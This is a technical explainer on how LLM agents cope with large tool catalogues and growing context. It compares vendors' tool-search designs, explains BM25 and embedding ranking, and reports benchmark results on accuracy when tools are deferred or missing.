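In the third condition, the model needed a fact from early in a conversation, such as the location of an office, to make a tool call much later. The user had stated the fact in ordinary language in half of the conversations, and a tool had returned it as structured data in the other half. The table shows accuracy in conversations of 10,000 and 80,000 tokens.

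| Model | Fact from the user, 10,000 → 80,000 tokens | Fact from a tool result, 10,000 → 80,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% → 99% | 38% → 19% |
| BitAgent-8B | 49% → 28% | 87% → 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40% → 10% | 23% → 2% |
| ToolACE-8B | 24% → 10% | 91% → 29% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 15% → 5% | 82% → 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% → 24% | 22% → 10% |

Every model became less accurate in longer conversations when the fact it had to recall was in a tool result. Llama 3.1 70B recalled facts the user had stated almost perfectly at every length, so length alone did not prevent that model from recalling a fact. By contrast, ToolACE and BitAgent, two small models specialized in tool calls, did better with structured data.

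All nine models are now old (the GPT-4o version dates from November 2024), so the scores are a poor guide to the current leading models. They are more relevant to developers who run small open models on their own hardware, because a long tool list can still cause those models to produce malformed calls.

### Is it the number of tools or their similarity?

Some of the performance loss in *LongFuncEval* that appears to come from the number of tools may come from their similarity. Kate and colleagues added tools at random, but the benchmark they drew from contains many near-duplicates. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `calc_area_triangle`, `calculate_triangle_area` and `calculate_area`. Kate and colleagues removed duplicates only when the names were identical, so a longer list was also more likely to contain a tool that did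 almost the same job as the correct one. If a model chose that tool, the scoring would have counted it as a mistake.

A model can choose the wrong tool even from a very short list if the tools are similar. Repantis and colleagues at Meta used a search program to rank tools by how well they matched a request, then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to choose one. The model chose correctly 87.1 percent of the time when it always received the top five tools, and 93.1 percent when a trained program set the number of tools for each request, usually to fewer than five. The gap was wider for requests where the search had ranked the right tool between second and fifth, so that at least one other tool looked like a better match. On those requests, the model chose correctly 60.9 percent of the time with five tools and 76.8 percent with the adjusted lists.

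Five definitions take up almost no space in a modern context window, so length can't explain those errors. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of similarity, because a shorter list also leaves fewer wrong tools to choose from. Still, its results agree with tests by Anand and Chattaraj, in which several models made many wrong calls with only a dozen working tools and some look-alikes. Repantis and colleagues also cite work by Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, who found that accuracy fell when they added tools similar in meaning to the correct one.

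In real catalogues, adding tools also makes it more likely that some will be similar. If each additional tool had a 0.5 percent chance of being easy to confuse with the one a task needs, a list of 50 additional tools would have a 22 percent chance of containing at least one confusing tool, and a list of 1,000 would almost certainly contain one. The chance is probably higher for common operations, given that Li and colleagues found 169 email tools with the same name.

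Most likely, similarity between tools causes errors at any list length, while the number of tools directly affects mainly weaker models, which lose track of the format or the list. A large catalogue probably harms leading models mainly because it contains more plausible alternatives. A cleaner experiment would keep the list length fixed and vary only how closely the other tools resemble the correct one.

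### The limit of 30 to 50 tools

Developers often work with a limit from Anthropic's documentation page *Tool search tool*, which warns that Claude's ability to pick the right tool "degrades significantly once you exceed 30–50 available tools". Anthropic gives this as a reason to use its search feature. The page cites no measurement for the range and does not name the Claude models it applies to, so the limit is best understood as a rule of thumb from a company that can observe a great deal of tool use.

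Even ordinary agents can exceed this limit. GitHub's server had 51 tools when Mastouri and colleagues counted them, so connecting to that server alone puts an agent past the upper end. Anthropic's five-server example has 58 tools.

Published results do not show a sudden drop at that point. *LongFuncEval* tested no lists shorter than about 49 tools, yet the highest scores of the nine older models on the simplest questions were between 81 and 94 percent. Without shorter lists for comparison, the study can't rule out that the models had already lost some accuracy by 49 tools. It does show that models much weaker than today's could choose from about 50 short definitions and usually get the call right.

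Staying well below a fixed limit of 30 tools doesn't guarantee a good choice either, since Sonnet 4.6 made errors with only five. Tool definitions also vary in length. Fifty would take up about 8,000 tokens at the average length in *LongFuncEval* and 47,500 at the average in the five-server setup. A developer would learn more from testing an agent on requests that several tools in the catalogue seem to fit than from counting the tools.

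### How tool results pile up

Tool definitions stay the same length throughout a task, but tool results accumulate. An agent that makes 100 calls, each returning 5,000 tokens, collects 500,000 tokens of results, nine times the length of the five-server definitions. Because the host resends the conversation with every request, the model processes about 25 million tokens of results over the task. At Fable 5.2's prices, processing them would cost about $10 with caching and $200 without it.

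The second and third conditions of *LongFuncEval* suggest that this material can do at least as much harm as a long tool list. After a few dozen calls, even an agent with only ten tools has to find the facts it needs among old search results, error messages and records that were relevant to an earlier step.

Hosts can make room in several ways. Clearing removes old tool results from the conversation but leaves the record of the calls, so the model can still see what it did. In compaction, the model summarizes the conversation so far, and the host continues from the summary. A memory tool lets the model save notes outside the context window and read them later. claudekit, a site that tracks updates to Claude, lists all three among the features Fable 5 supported at launch. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens and improves its work by using its own notes. A task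 that long can't fit into a one-million-token window, so the agent has to leave something out.

Clearing works well for results that the agent has finished with or can easily fetch again. If it clears a file's contents from the context and later needs one line, it can reopen the file with another call. But the model has to notice that something is missing, and it may guess instead. Some calls are also unsafe to repeat. For example, an agent that has lost the confirmation number for an order can't get it back by placing the order again.

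A summary can preserve the confirmation number, but only if the model identifies it as important at the time. In the third condition of *LongFuncEval*, the office location became useful many turns after it first appeared, and nothing had indicated that it would be needed. A summary may also make a fact easier to use. Llama 3.1 70B almost always used a location that the user had stated in plain words, but mostly failed when the location came as structured data. Rewriting the data as a sentence might have helped that model, though possibly not ToolACE or BitAgent, which did better with the structured form.

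Clearing also costs money, because it changes earlier text and so invalidates the cache from that point on. Suppose a host cuts a conversation on Fable 5.2 from 500,000 tokens to 100,000, and nearly all of the remaining text comes after the first change. Writing that text to the cache again costs about $1, and each later request then saves about 8 cents, so the host recovers its money after about a dozen requests. Clearing a large batch occasionally therefore makes more sense than removing each result as soon as the agent has read it. Clearing to improve accuracy may be worthwhile even when it costs more than it saves.

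### When an agent should look things up instead

An agent can load a long document or a tool catalogue in full, or it can start with short descriptions and open the details when it needs them, which is called progressive disclosure. Deferred loading applies this idea to tools. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested progressive disclosure on questions about novels, with the novels stored as files that the agent could search and read.

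They compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent had only the raw text of the book. In the second, which they call flat, the agent always saw one short description of the book and could open an index that described each chapter or passage, and then the passage itself. In the third, which they call hierarchical, the agent had the descriptions of all the passages in its context window from the start, so this arrangement is the closest of the three to loading every tool definition.

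With a single book, the benefit depended on the program that ran the model. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-5.4 mini scored 89 to 90 percent on multiple-choice questions with the raw text, the flat index and the hierarchical index. The logs show that the index made no difference because the agent searched the raw text for names from the question and read only the passages that matched. In Pi, another agent program, the same model scored 89 percent with the raw text, 91 percent with the flat index and only 64 percent with the hierarchical one. He and colleagues attribute the drop to the descriptions, which filled the context before the model had chosen a passage. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such drop in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where it scored 74 percent with the raw text and 87 percent with either index.

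The researchers then gave the agents several books at once, so they had to find the right one before answering. The table shows the scores, out of 100, of Codex with GPT-5.4 mini on open questions in English.

| Number of books | Raw text | Flat index | Hierarchical index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 75 | 74 |
| 5 | 66 | 71 | 67 |
| 10 | 58 | 58 | 61 |
| 20 | 26 | 46 | 27 |

This agent didn't need the flat index with one book, and the index was clearly better than the raw text only with twenty. The gap at twenty is a little more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The hierarchical index stopped being useful at twenty books, when it had to keep the descriptions for all of them in context. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 benefited less from the flat index on the same kind of question, scoring 35 with it and 30 without it at twenty books.

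The pattern did not hold for every kind of question. On Chinese novels, Haiku 4.5 scored 50 with the raw text of twenty books and 40 with the flat index, while GPT-5.4 mini scored below 10 with either. The multiple-choice questions were a weaker test because they were about famous English novels that the models had probably memorized. Agents sometimes answered correctly after only a few calls, before they had read enough to find the passage.

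Both models in the multi-book test were small, and a stronger one might manage more than twenty books without an index. Tools also differ from books because an agent can't search tool definitions outside its context window unless the host gives it a way to, whereas Codex could do without the index by searching the raw text.

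## How does tool search work?

Tool search lets an agent search tool definitions that are outside its context window. At first, the host shows the model only a search tool and a few tools it needs all the time, then adds others when a search returns them. The model then chooses from a short list, but it can't choose a tool that the search missed.

### From the request to the call

Suppose a customer-support agent has 400 tools, and an employee writes, "Tell the customer their refund is done." The context window contains this request and the definitions of three tools: the search tool, `get_ticket` and `get_customer`. None of these can send a message, so the model calls the search tool with a query it writes itself, such as "send email to customer".

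A search program compares the query with the deferred definitions and returns the best matches, perhaps `send_email`, `send_sms` and three others. Their full definitions enter the context window, and the model can then call `send_email` as it would any other tool.

Tool search can fail in some ways that don't arise when the host loads the whole catalogue. The model may tell the user that it can't send messages, for example, because it doesn't realize that a suitable tool exists. It may also write a query that matches nothing. In Anthropic's version, this returns an empty list rather than an error, so the model has to decide whether to try other words or give up. Microsoft's *Enable tool search in a toolbox (preview)* advises developers to instruct the model to search before it tells a user that it can't help.

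### Three vendors' designs

Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Tool search* and Microsoft's *Tool search* describe three versions of this process, which differ mainly in what the model sees before it searches and how it calls a tool it has found.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible before a search | search tool, permanent tools | the same, plus short descriptions of what is searchable | search tool, calling tool, permanent tools |
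| Who runs the search | Anthropic or the developer | OpenAI or the developer | Microsoft |
| How the model calls a found tool | directly | directly | through the calling tool |
| Models | Claude 4.5 generation and later | GPT-5.4 and later | any model that can call tools |

In Anthropic's version, the developer sets `defer_loading: true` on each tool to be deferred. At least one tool, normally the search tool, has to stay visible. The host still sends every definition with every request, because Anthropic's servers need them to run the search. Deferred loading therefore shrinks the model's context but not the request. One request can include up to 10,000 deferred tools.

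The search returns references, which are little more than tool names, and Anthropic's servers expand them into full definitions before the model continues. The references stay in the conversation, so the model can use the same tool again later without another search. Developers can replace the built-in search methods with their own, and Anthropic expands the results in the same way as long as they are references in the same format.

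OpenAI lets developers group tools into namespaces. A namespace called `crm` might contain the tools for looking up customers and listing their orders. At first the context window contains only the namespace's name and description, and a search loads the tools inside it. If a developer defers a tool without putting it in a namespace, the tool's name and description are still in the context window, so deferring it mainly leaves out the parameter schema. OpenAI recommends using namespaces or MCP servers, which its models were mainly trained to search, and suggests putting fewer than ten tools in each namespace. Under that limit, a catalogue of 1,000 tools would need more than a hundred namespaces, whose descriptions would all stay in the context window.

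The search can run on OpenAI's servers, which is simpler when the developer knows the full list of tools in advance. Alternatively, the model writes a search call and stops, and the developer's own program does the lookup. This suits applications whose tools depend on the project or customer. The program can return tools that were missing from the original request, but OpenAI warns developers to check these definitions and include only ones they trust. In both cases, the new definitions go at the end of the context, which preserves the cache.

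OpenAI's software kit for building agents includes a ready-made version of the developer-run search. According to OpenAI's *toolSearchTool*, the model gives this search a list of paths to the tools it needs instead of a query in ordinary language. So the model, which has already read the names and descriptions, presumably does much of the matching itself.

Microsoft's version is part of Foundry, its platform for building agents. It replaces the tool list with two tools, `tool_search` and `call_tool`. The model sends `tool_search` a description of what it needs, reads the definitions that come back, and passes the chosen tool's name and arguments to `call_tool`. `call_tool` is needed because many hosts reject calls to tools that were not in the original list. Since both are ordinary tools, the design needs no special support from the model's developer.

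The same arrangement works for even larger catalogues. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) used a server with one search tool and one calling tool to provide access to 18,505 tools, nearly twice Anthropic's limit. Almost 17,000 of them were operations of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

The disadvantage is that every call has the same name, `call_tool`. Anthropic's strict mode can force a found tool's arguments to fit its schema because Anthropic can tell which tool the model is calling. A model provider that sees only `call_tool` can't easily do this, and a host that grants permission by tool name has to find the tool's name in the call's arguments.

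### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Both of the leading coding agents now search for MCP tools by default. According to Anthropic, Claude Code initially loads only the tool names and each server's instructions into the context window. If a name takes about ten tokens, 1,000 names take about 10,000 tokens, roughly a hundredth of what full definitions would take. Names such as `send_email` show the model which tools exist before it searches, but a misleading name can do more harm without a description.

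Claude Code still loads all tool definitions at the start for some older models and cloud deployments. It also did this when a company routed requests through its own gateway, until version 2.1.304 removed that exception, according to Anthropic. After compaction, the agent has to search again for any tools it found in the summarized part of the conversation.

Developers can also make the search conditional. Anthropic's *Scale to many tools with tool search* describes a setting, `auto`, that loads all the definitions unless they would take up at least 10 percent of the context window. The definitions in the five-server setup take up 55,000 tokens, so Claude Code would defer them in a 200,000-token window but load them all in a one-million-token window.

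Codex has used tool search for MCP tools by default since version 0.143.0, according to OpenAI's release notes. An earlier change to Codex's source code moved its keyword search to OpenAI's developer-run format, so Codex itself did the lookup and passed the results to the model. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, skips tool search and loads every definition when there are fewer than roughly 30 tools, because the saving would not justify the extra step.

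### Pattern matching and BM25

The simplest way to search a catalogue is to look for a pattern of characters. In Anthropic's pattern-matching version, the model writes the pattern as a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns. For example, `email|message|notify` matches any tool whose definition contains at least one of those three strings. The search is not case-sensitive and covers the names and descriptions of tools and their parameters. If the names of all GitHub's tools start with `github_`, a single pattern can find them all.

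A pattern either matches or it doesn't, so it can't show which of fifty matching tools is best. It also finds accidental matches; for example, the pattern `order` would match a tool for drawing borders.

BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, ranks texts by the words they share with a query. Anthropic offers it as the alternative to patterns, and the model then writes its query in ordinary language. In a common version, the score is:

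```
score of a tool = the sum, over all words in the query, of

    rarity × f × (k + 1) ÷ (f + k × (1 − b + b × L ÷ A))

rarity = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

f = number of times the word occurs in the tool's definition
L = number of words in the definition
A = average number of words in a definition
N = number of tools in the catalogue
n = number of tools whose definitions contain the word
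k, b = settings, often 1.2 and 0.75
```

The rarity term gives more weight to unusual words. In a catalogue of 1,000 tools, a word that occurs in only one definition has a rarity of 6.5, and a word that occurs in half of them has a rarity of 0.7. Repeating a word raises a definition's score, but by less each time. In a definition of average length, one occurrence multiplies the rarity by 1 and two multiply it by 1.375, and the multiplier never exceeds 2.2 however often the word is repeated. The setting k controls how quickly the multiplier levels off.

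The part with L and A corrects for length, since a long definition is more likely to contain any given word by chance. In a definition twice the average length, one occurrence of a word multiplies its rarity by only 0.71. The setting b controls the strength of this correction, and a value of zero turns it off. If a word doesn't occur in a definition, f is zero and the word adds nothing to the score.

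### An example with four tools

Suppose the support agent's catalogue has only four tools, and the host searches it with the staff member's own words, "tell the customer their refund is done". The program ignores common words such as "the" and "is", which leaves "tell", "customer", "refund" and "done". It also splits tool names at the underscores. For simplicity, it searches only names and descriptions. Each tool's definition has six words left after the common ones are removed.

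| Tool | Description | Words shared with the query | Score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund` | Pay a customer back for an order. | customer, refund | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| `get_refund_status` | Check the progress of a refund. | refund (twice) | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| `update_customer` | Change the contact details of a customer. | customer (twice) | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| `send_email` | Send a message to an email address. | none | 0 | 1.69 |

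The tool the agent needs, `send_email`, scores zero. Its description is accurate but covers how the tool works, while the request describes what the staff member hopes to achieve. The top result, `issue_refund`, would pay the customer a second time. A capable model would probably search again because none of the three matching tools sends messages, but it would have no indication that `send_email` exists.

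If the developer changes the description of `send_email` to "Send an email, for example to tell a customer about an order or refund", the tool shares three words with the query and moves to the top, as the last column shows. "Tell" contributes 1.06 of its 1.69 points because no other tool's definition contains it. The other tools' scores fall because "customer" and "refund" now occur in three of the four definitions and so count for less. In a catalogue of hundreds of tools, one new description would hardly affect the other scores, but if every developer added "customer", the word would no longer help any tool rank higher.

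A better query can help as much as a better description. With the original description, the query "send email" gives `send_email` a score of 3.31 and the other tools zero. This is a good reason to let the model write the query, as all three vendors do, but the model could still write "notify customer", which would give `send_email` zero again.

Microsoft found the same problem when it tested its search. A tool named `execute_query` might have the description "runs a query against the configured database", which is correct but contains none of the words someone would use to ask for a sales dashboard. Foundry therefore lets developers attach extra search words, such as "analytics" or "reporting", that the model never sees. Developers can use these words to get the tool onto the shortlist and write the description to help the model choose from it.

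### Embeddings and reranking

Embeddings can match a request to a tool that shares no words with it. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The search program computes the lists for all the tools in advance, computes one for the query, and compares them by cosine similarity:

```
cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)
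```

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. If each list is treated as an arrow in space, |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

If embeddings had only two numbers, one for communication and one for payments, the refund request might be (0.8, 0.6), since it involves both. `send_email` might be (1, 0) and `issue_refund` (0, 1). The request's similarity would then be 0.8 to `send_email` and 0.6 to `issue_refund`, so `send_email` would come first even though it shares no words with the request. An embedding model that gave more weight to the word "refund" could reverse the order. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and individual numbers rarely have such a clear meaning.

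Embeddings don't help much in telling near-duplicate tools apart. The many tools named `send_email` that Li and colleagues found would probably have very similar embeddings, so small differences in wording would determine which ones made the shortlist. Embedding search can also miss exact terms, such as an error code or a product name, that a keyword search would find. Anthropic's built-in search methods don't use embeddings, but a developer can add them through a custom search.

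Reranking adds a slower, more careful step. A quick search first selects, say, 50 candidates. A larger model then reads the query together with each candidate and scores the pair. Because the model reads both texts at once, it can take into account that the customer has already received the refund and only needs to hear about it. A comparison of separately computed embeddings may miss this.

That takes 50 runs of the larger model for each search. Reranking also can't recover a tool that the quick search left out, so if the first step used the keywords in the example above, `send_email` would still be missing. Microsoft decided against reranking in Foundry because of hardware costs. Foundry instead uses an improved keyword search, which came close to a reranker or slightly beat it in two of the three categories Microsoft tested.

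### Asking for a missing capability

To search for a tool, a model must be able to describe roughly what it needs. *MCP-Zero* (Fei, Zheng and Feng, 2025) uses a fixed format for this description. A model that can't solve the task with its own knowledge is instructed to write two lines, one naming the kind of server it needs and the other the operation. For the refund message, these might be "email service" and "send a message to a customer".

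The search then works in two stages. It compares the server line with the descriptions of all the servers and keeps the closest ones, and it compares the operation line with the tools on those servers. Server descriptions are often a single sentence, so Fei and colleagues had a language model write a longer summary of each server with examples of its use. The program compares the request with both versions and keeps the higher similarity. It ranks the tools with this formula:

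```
score = (server similarity × tool similarity) × the larger of the two
```

The last factor favors tools that match very well on one of the two lines. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.4 have the same product as 0.6 and 0.6, but they score 0.32 instead of 0.22.

Fei and colleagues found that searches located the right tool much more often when the model wrote the request than when the user's own words were used. Their method has a smaller advantage over current products, because the vendors' search tools also let the model write its own queries and repeat them during a task. It still differs from those products in dividing each request into a server and an operation.

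This division narrows the search quickly, but leaving out the right server also rules out all of its tools. If each stage keeps the right option 95 percent of the time, the two together keep it only about 90 percent of the time.

The method also depends on good descriptions. Fei and colleagues began with 396 servers and kept the 308 with adequate documentation, so their catalogue was better described than the one most agents would search. *SING* (2026), a later paper on tool discovery, criticizes MCP-Zero for relying on descriptions that are often incomplete or ambiguous, citing the survey by Hasan and colleagues as evidence.

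MCP-Zero is also meant to let the model refine its request when the first results are unsuitable. *ETOM* (2025), a benchmark for agents that use MCP tools, reports finding no details of this step in MCP-Zero's paper or code. It uses its own version instead, in which a language model first divides the task into parts.

Other designs search a hierarchy with more levels or different links. AnyTool, from 2024, searches from category to tool to individual operation. OpenAI's namespaces also form a simple hierarchy, but the model itself reads the upper-level descriptions. *SING* uses a graph that connects tasks, servers and tools, so a search can return tools that are needed together. For example, an agent that needs `send_email` may also need `get_customer` to find the address, although the two definitions have little in common.

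Even a perfect ranking of tools against the user's first request would miss some that the agent needs later. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues give the example of a request to fix a broken app, which may require a tool called `list_managed_identities`. Nothing in the request suggests that tool, and the agent has reason to look for it only after investigating the fault. Agents therefore have to search again as they learn more about a task.

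### Tools that stay loaded

Searching for the same tool in every conversation wastes time, so all three vendors let developers keep some tools loaded at all times. Anthropic recommends this for the three to five tools an agent uses most. Claude Code always loads its core tools for running commands and for reading and editing files, and developers can exempt a whole MCP server from deferral.

Keeping a tool's definition loaded can cost less than searching for it. Suppose the conversation is 100,000 tokens long and a search requires one extra request to the model. Rereading the conversation for that request costs about 2 cents at Fable 5.2's price for cached tokens. Keeping a 950-token definition loaded costs about the same over a hundred requests. A tool that the agent uses in most conversations should therefore stay loaded, while one it uses once a month should stay deferred.

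Rarely used tools can still be very important. Microsoft gives the examples of replacing a compromised password or key and recovering from a failed software release. Such tools would never be kept loaded based on usage alone, so a developer has to pin them by hand or make sure a search will find them.

Foundry also pins tools automatically. It records which tools each user's agent calls most often, adds them to the visible list after a short warm-up period, and drops them when their use declines. Frequent changes to the list would undo much of the saving from caching. Automatic pinning may also reinforce itself. If a catalogue has two equally good email tools and the agent happens to use one more at first, Foundry will pin that one, and the model will have little reason to search for the other.

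## Does tool search make agents more accurate?

Tool search makes an agent more accurate if it prevents more failures caused by irrelevant tools than it causes by missing tools the agent needs. That is true of some agents and not others. Among the companies that offer tool search, Anthropic reported large gains in accuracy, OpenAI no change and Microsoft a small loss.

### The vendors' own tests

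Each vendor compared an agent that had all its tools loaded with one that had to search for most of them.

| Vendor and date | Model | Accuracy with all tools loaded | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 49% | 74% |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.5% | 88.1% |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | not given | the same |
| Microsoft, July 2026 | not given | not given | about 4% lower |

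Anthropic ran internal tests with large sets of MCP tools but doesn't give the number of tools or tasks. OpenAI used 250 tasks from MCP Atlas, a public benchmark, and connected all 36 of the benchmark's servers. Microsoft's tool search came within about 4 percent of the results with the full catalogue only after Microsoft improved the text it searches.

Loading every tool definition always makes the right tool available, but a search can miss it. Anthropic's accuracy gains from tool search must therefore come from the shorter context. This means the irrelevant definitions had lowered accuracy by at least 25 percentage points for Opus 4 and 8.6 for Opus 4.5. The newer model gained less partly because it had fewer failures to fix. Search removed about half of Opus 4's failures and two fifths of Opus 4.5's.

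All three vendors also reported using far fewer tokens, but they counted different things. Anthropic's 85 percent is the reduction in context when a search tool and a few results replace 50 or more loaded tool definitions. OpenAI's 47 percent covers all the tokens used in a task, including tool results, which tool search doesn't shorten. Microsoft measured savings of more than 60 percent with 50 tools and more than 97 percent with 1,000.

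### Missing tools and distraction

An experiment can explain the disagreement only if it measures the harm from missing tools and the harm from irrelevant tools separately. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) did this with a benchmark built from 121 live MCP servers.

Each task began with an agent pursuing a realistic goal on the servers. If it succeeded, a second model turned the record of its calls into a request and a list of required effects. For example, one request is to compare Apple, Microsoft and Google, and one of its required effects is that the agent has fetched a year of share prices, using either of two accepted tools. During the test, the agents receive recorded server responses, so every model works with the same data.

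In the main test, 24 models attempted 750 tasks, and a task counted as solved only if the model succeeded in all three attempts. The host gave each model the tools it needed plus eight others. The best model, Qwen3.7-Max, solved 51 percent of the tasks and the weakest solved 7 percent, while 31 percent of the tasks were not solved by any model. Across all models, the success rate fell from 39 percent on tasks with a chain of one or two tools to 13 percent on those with five or more.

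Human reviewers agreed with 95 percent of the passes they checked, but would also have passed half of the runs that the scoring program failed. The scores therefore understate what the models can do, and comparisons between conditions are more informative than the scores themselves.

In the catalogue experiment, Kamiński and colleagues took 150 of the tasks and no longer guaranteed that the model would have the right tools. A search program used embeddings to compare each task's text with the names and descriptions of all 1,168 tools, then gave the model the closest 4, 8, 16 or 32. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in a single attempt. The second column shows reachability, here the share of tasks for which the model had every tool it needed.

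| Tools offered | Reachability | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | MiniMax M3 | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8, hand-picked | 100% | 37.3 | 42.7 | 44.0 | 54.0 |
| 4 from search | 36.7% | 16.7 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 22.7 |
| 8 from search | 48.0% | 21.3 | 24.7 | 24.0 | 30.7 |
| 16 from search | 62.7% | 24.0 | 33.3 | 31.3 | 38.0 |
| 32 from search | 75.3% | 28.7 | 34.7 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| All 1,168 | 100% | – | – | 36.0 | – |

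Missing tools lowered MiniMax M3's score more than distraction did. When eight tools from the search replaced the eight hand-picked ones, the list stayed the same length but often lacked a tool the task needed, and the score fell by 20 points. With all 1,168 tools, nothing was missing, but distraction lowered the score by 8 points. For this model, loading every tool worked better than a search that returned eight tools and about as well as one that returned 32.

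Each score has a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 20-point loss but could explain much of the 8-point one. The larger loss also appeared in an earlier experiment with a different sample of 150 tasks. Switching from hand-picked tools to eight from the search lowered Qwen3.7-Max's score by 20.6 points in that experiment and 23.3 in this one. Kamiński and colleagues tested the full catalogue on only one model, because the prompts were 10 to 30 times as long as in any other condition.

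### When a needed tool is missing

The models made 1,905 attempts at tasks for which the search had missed at least one needed tool, and only one succeeded. This is partly because of the scoring, which passes an agent only if it calls one of the listed tools for each required step. An agent that has none of the listed tools for a step can hardly pass, even if it finds another way to help the user.

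A smaller experiment, in which the agent could execute its calls, supports the same conclusion. Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, tested an agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 on 60 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated environment of everyday apps. The agent had 16 operations chosen by a search program. It succeeded on all 21 tasks for which the search had found every operation it needed, and on 2 of the other 39. Those 39 tasks may have been harder, but missing operations must have caused most of the failures, because the agent succeeded on 26 of the 39 when Zhang gave it exactly the operations it needed.

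If an agent always fails when a tool is missing, its success rate with search depends on two numbers:

```
success with search = reachability × success rate on reachable tasks
```

When the search returned eight tools, MiniMax M3 had every tool it needed in 48 percent of tasks and solved half of those, or 24 percent of all tasks. With the whole catalogue loaded, it solved 36 percent. To match that score, the model would need to have all the necessary tools in 72 percent of tasks, assuming it still solved half of them. When the search returned 32 tools, it found every necessary tool in 75 percent of tasks, and the model scored almost the same as with the whole catalogue.

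The same formula helps explain the vendors' results. Opus 4 failed about half of Anthropic's tasks with every tool loaded, so even a search that missed a fair number of tools could improve its accuracy. An agent that already does well with the full catalogue needs a nearly perfect search to improve.

It also explains why stronger models lost more points in the catalogue experiment. With eight tools from the search, Haiku 4.5 lost 16 points and Qwen3.7-Max lost 23, but all four models lost 42 to 45 percent of their original scores, because the search had made about half the tasks impossible for all of them. A company that upgraded its model but kept a poor search would get only part of the upgrade's benefit.

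Kamiński and colleagues searched once, using the user's own words, before the model started work. They also tried a two-stage version that picked servers first and then tools, which scored between 28 and 36 percent. In both versions, the model could not rephrase the query or search again if it noticed that something was missing. The vendors' search tools allow both, so their users would probably see a smaller loss than 20 points.

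### Why searches miss tools

Microsoft tested its search on ToolRet, a benchmark that Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*. ToolRet combines more than 30 older datasets into 7,615 requests and 43,215 tools, and each request comes with a list of the tools it needs. The tools are web APIs, code functions, and custom applications described in ordinary language. The table shows recall at 10 for three search methods.

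| Search method | Web APIs | Code functions | Custom applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| Microsoft's search | 46% | 40% | 41% |
| Embeddings with a large reranker | 46% | 38% | 49% |

Microsoft's search did much better than plain BM25, but it still missed more than half of the needed tools in every category. Search models that do well on ordinary documents also did poorly at finding tools. The best embedding model in the original study put every needed tool in the top ten results for only 32 percent of requests.

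One reason is that requests and tool definitions share few words, as in the earlier example of the refund message. The average overlap in ToolRet was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the document-search benchmarks that Shi and colleagues compared it with ranged from 0.11 to 0.34. Most search models were also trained on questions paired with passages of text, so their training included few examples of matching a goal to an operation.

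Many requests also need several tools. If a search has an independent 60 percent chance of finding each needed tool, it will find all the tools for a four-tool request only 13 percent of the time. Zhang found a similar drop on ToolRet, in an easier version where the search covered only the dataset each request came from. Five search methods found everything for 58 to 67 percent of requests that needed one tool, but for only 8 to 17 percent of those that needed four or more. This drop is hard to see in an average over all requests, because more than half of ToolRet's requests need only one tool.

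ToolRet is stricter than real use in one respect, since it usually accepts only one of several tools that would do the job. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for historical events on a particular date. Five tools could answer it, but the benchmark counts four of them as mistakes. Zhu and colleagues used language models to find at least one alternative set of tools for 75 percent of the requests. When they counted these alternatives as correct, the scores of eight search models on a standard ranking measure rose by 5 to 7 points on average.

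After this substantial correction, tool search still misses many tools. The correction may also be slightly too large, because language models judged which tools were equivalent. Shi and colleagues defend the original labels, arguing that similar tools often differ in details that matter, such as whether a news search can filter by language.

### Tests by competitors

Two companies with rival products have tested Anthropic's search tool and found that it often missed the right tool. Arcade, which sells a system that runs tools for agents, loaded 4,027 tools and tried 25 everyday requests, such as sending an email or posting a message in Slack. The expected tool appeared in the results for 56 percent of requests with pattern matching and 64 percent with BM25 (Gustin, 2025, *We Threw 4,000 Tools at Anthropic's New Tool Search. Here's What Happened*).

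With only 25 requests, the margin of error is almost 20 points either way. The scoring was also strict. Arcade counted a search as a failure when it returned `Youtube_SearchForVideos` instead of `Youtube_SearchVideos`, although the two names suggest much the same operation. Other failures are harder to excuse, such as not finding `Gmail_SendEmail` for a request to send an email. The test ended with the search results, so it didn't measure whether the model would have searched again after a failed search.

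Stacklok compared its own search product, MCP Optimizer, with Anthropic's competing tool search by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose tools with each. The right tool appeared in the results 98 percent of the time with MCP Optimizer and 48 percent with Anthropic's search, and the model chose correctly 94 and 34 percent of the time. Stacklok attributes the gap to search quality, and the figures mostly support this. But if the model had chosen equally well with both systems whenever the right tool appeared, it would have scored about 46 percent with Anthropic's search, so something else seems to account for the remaining 12 points.

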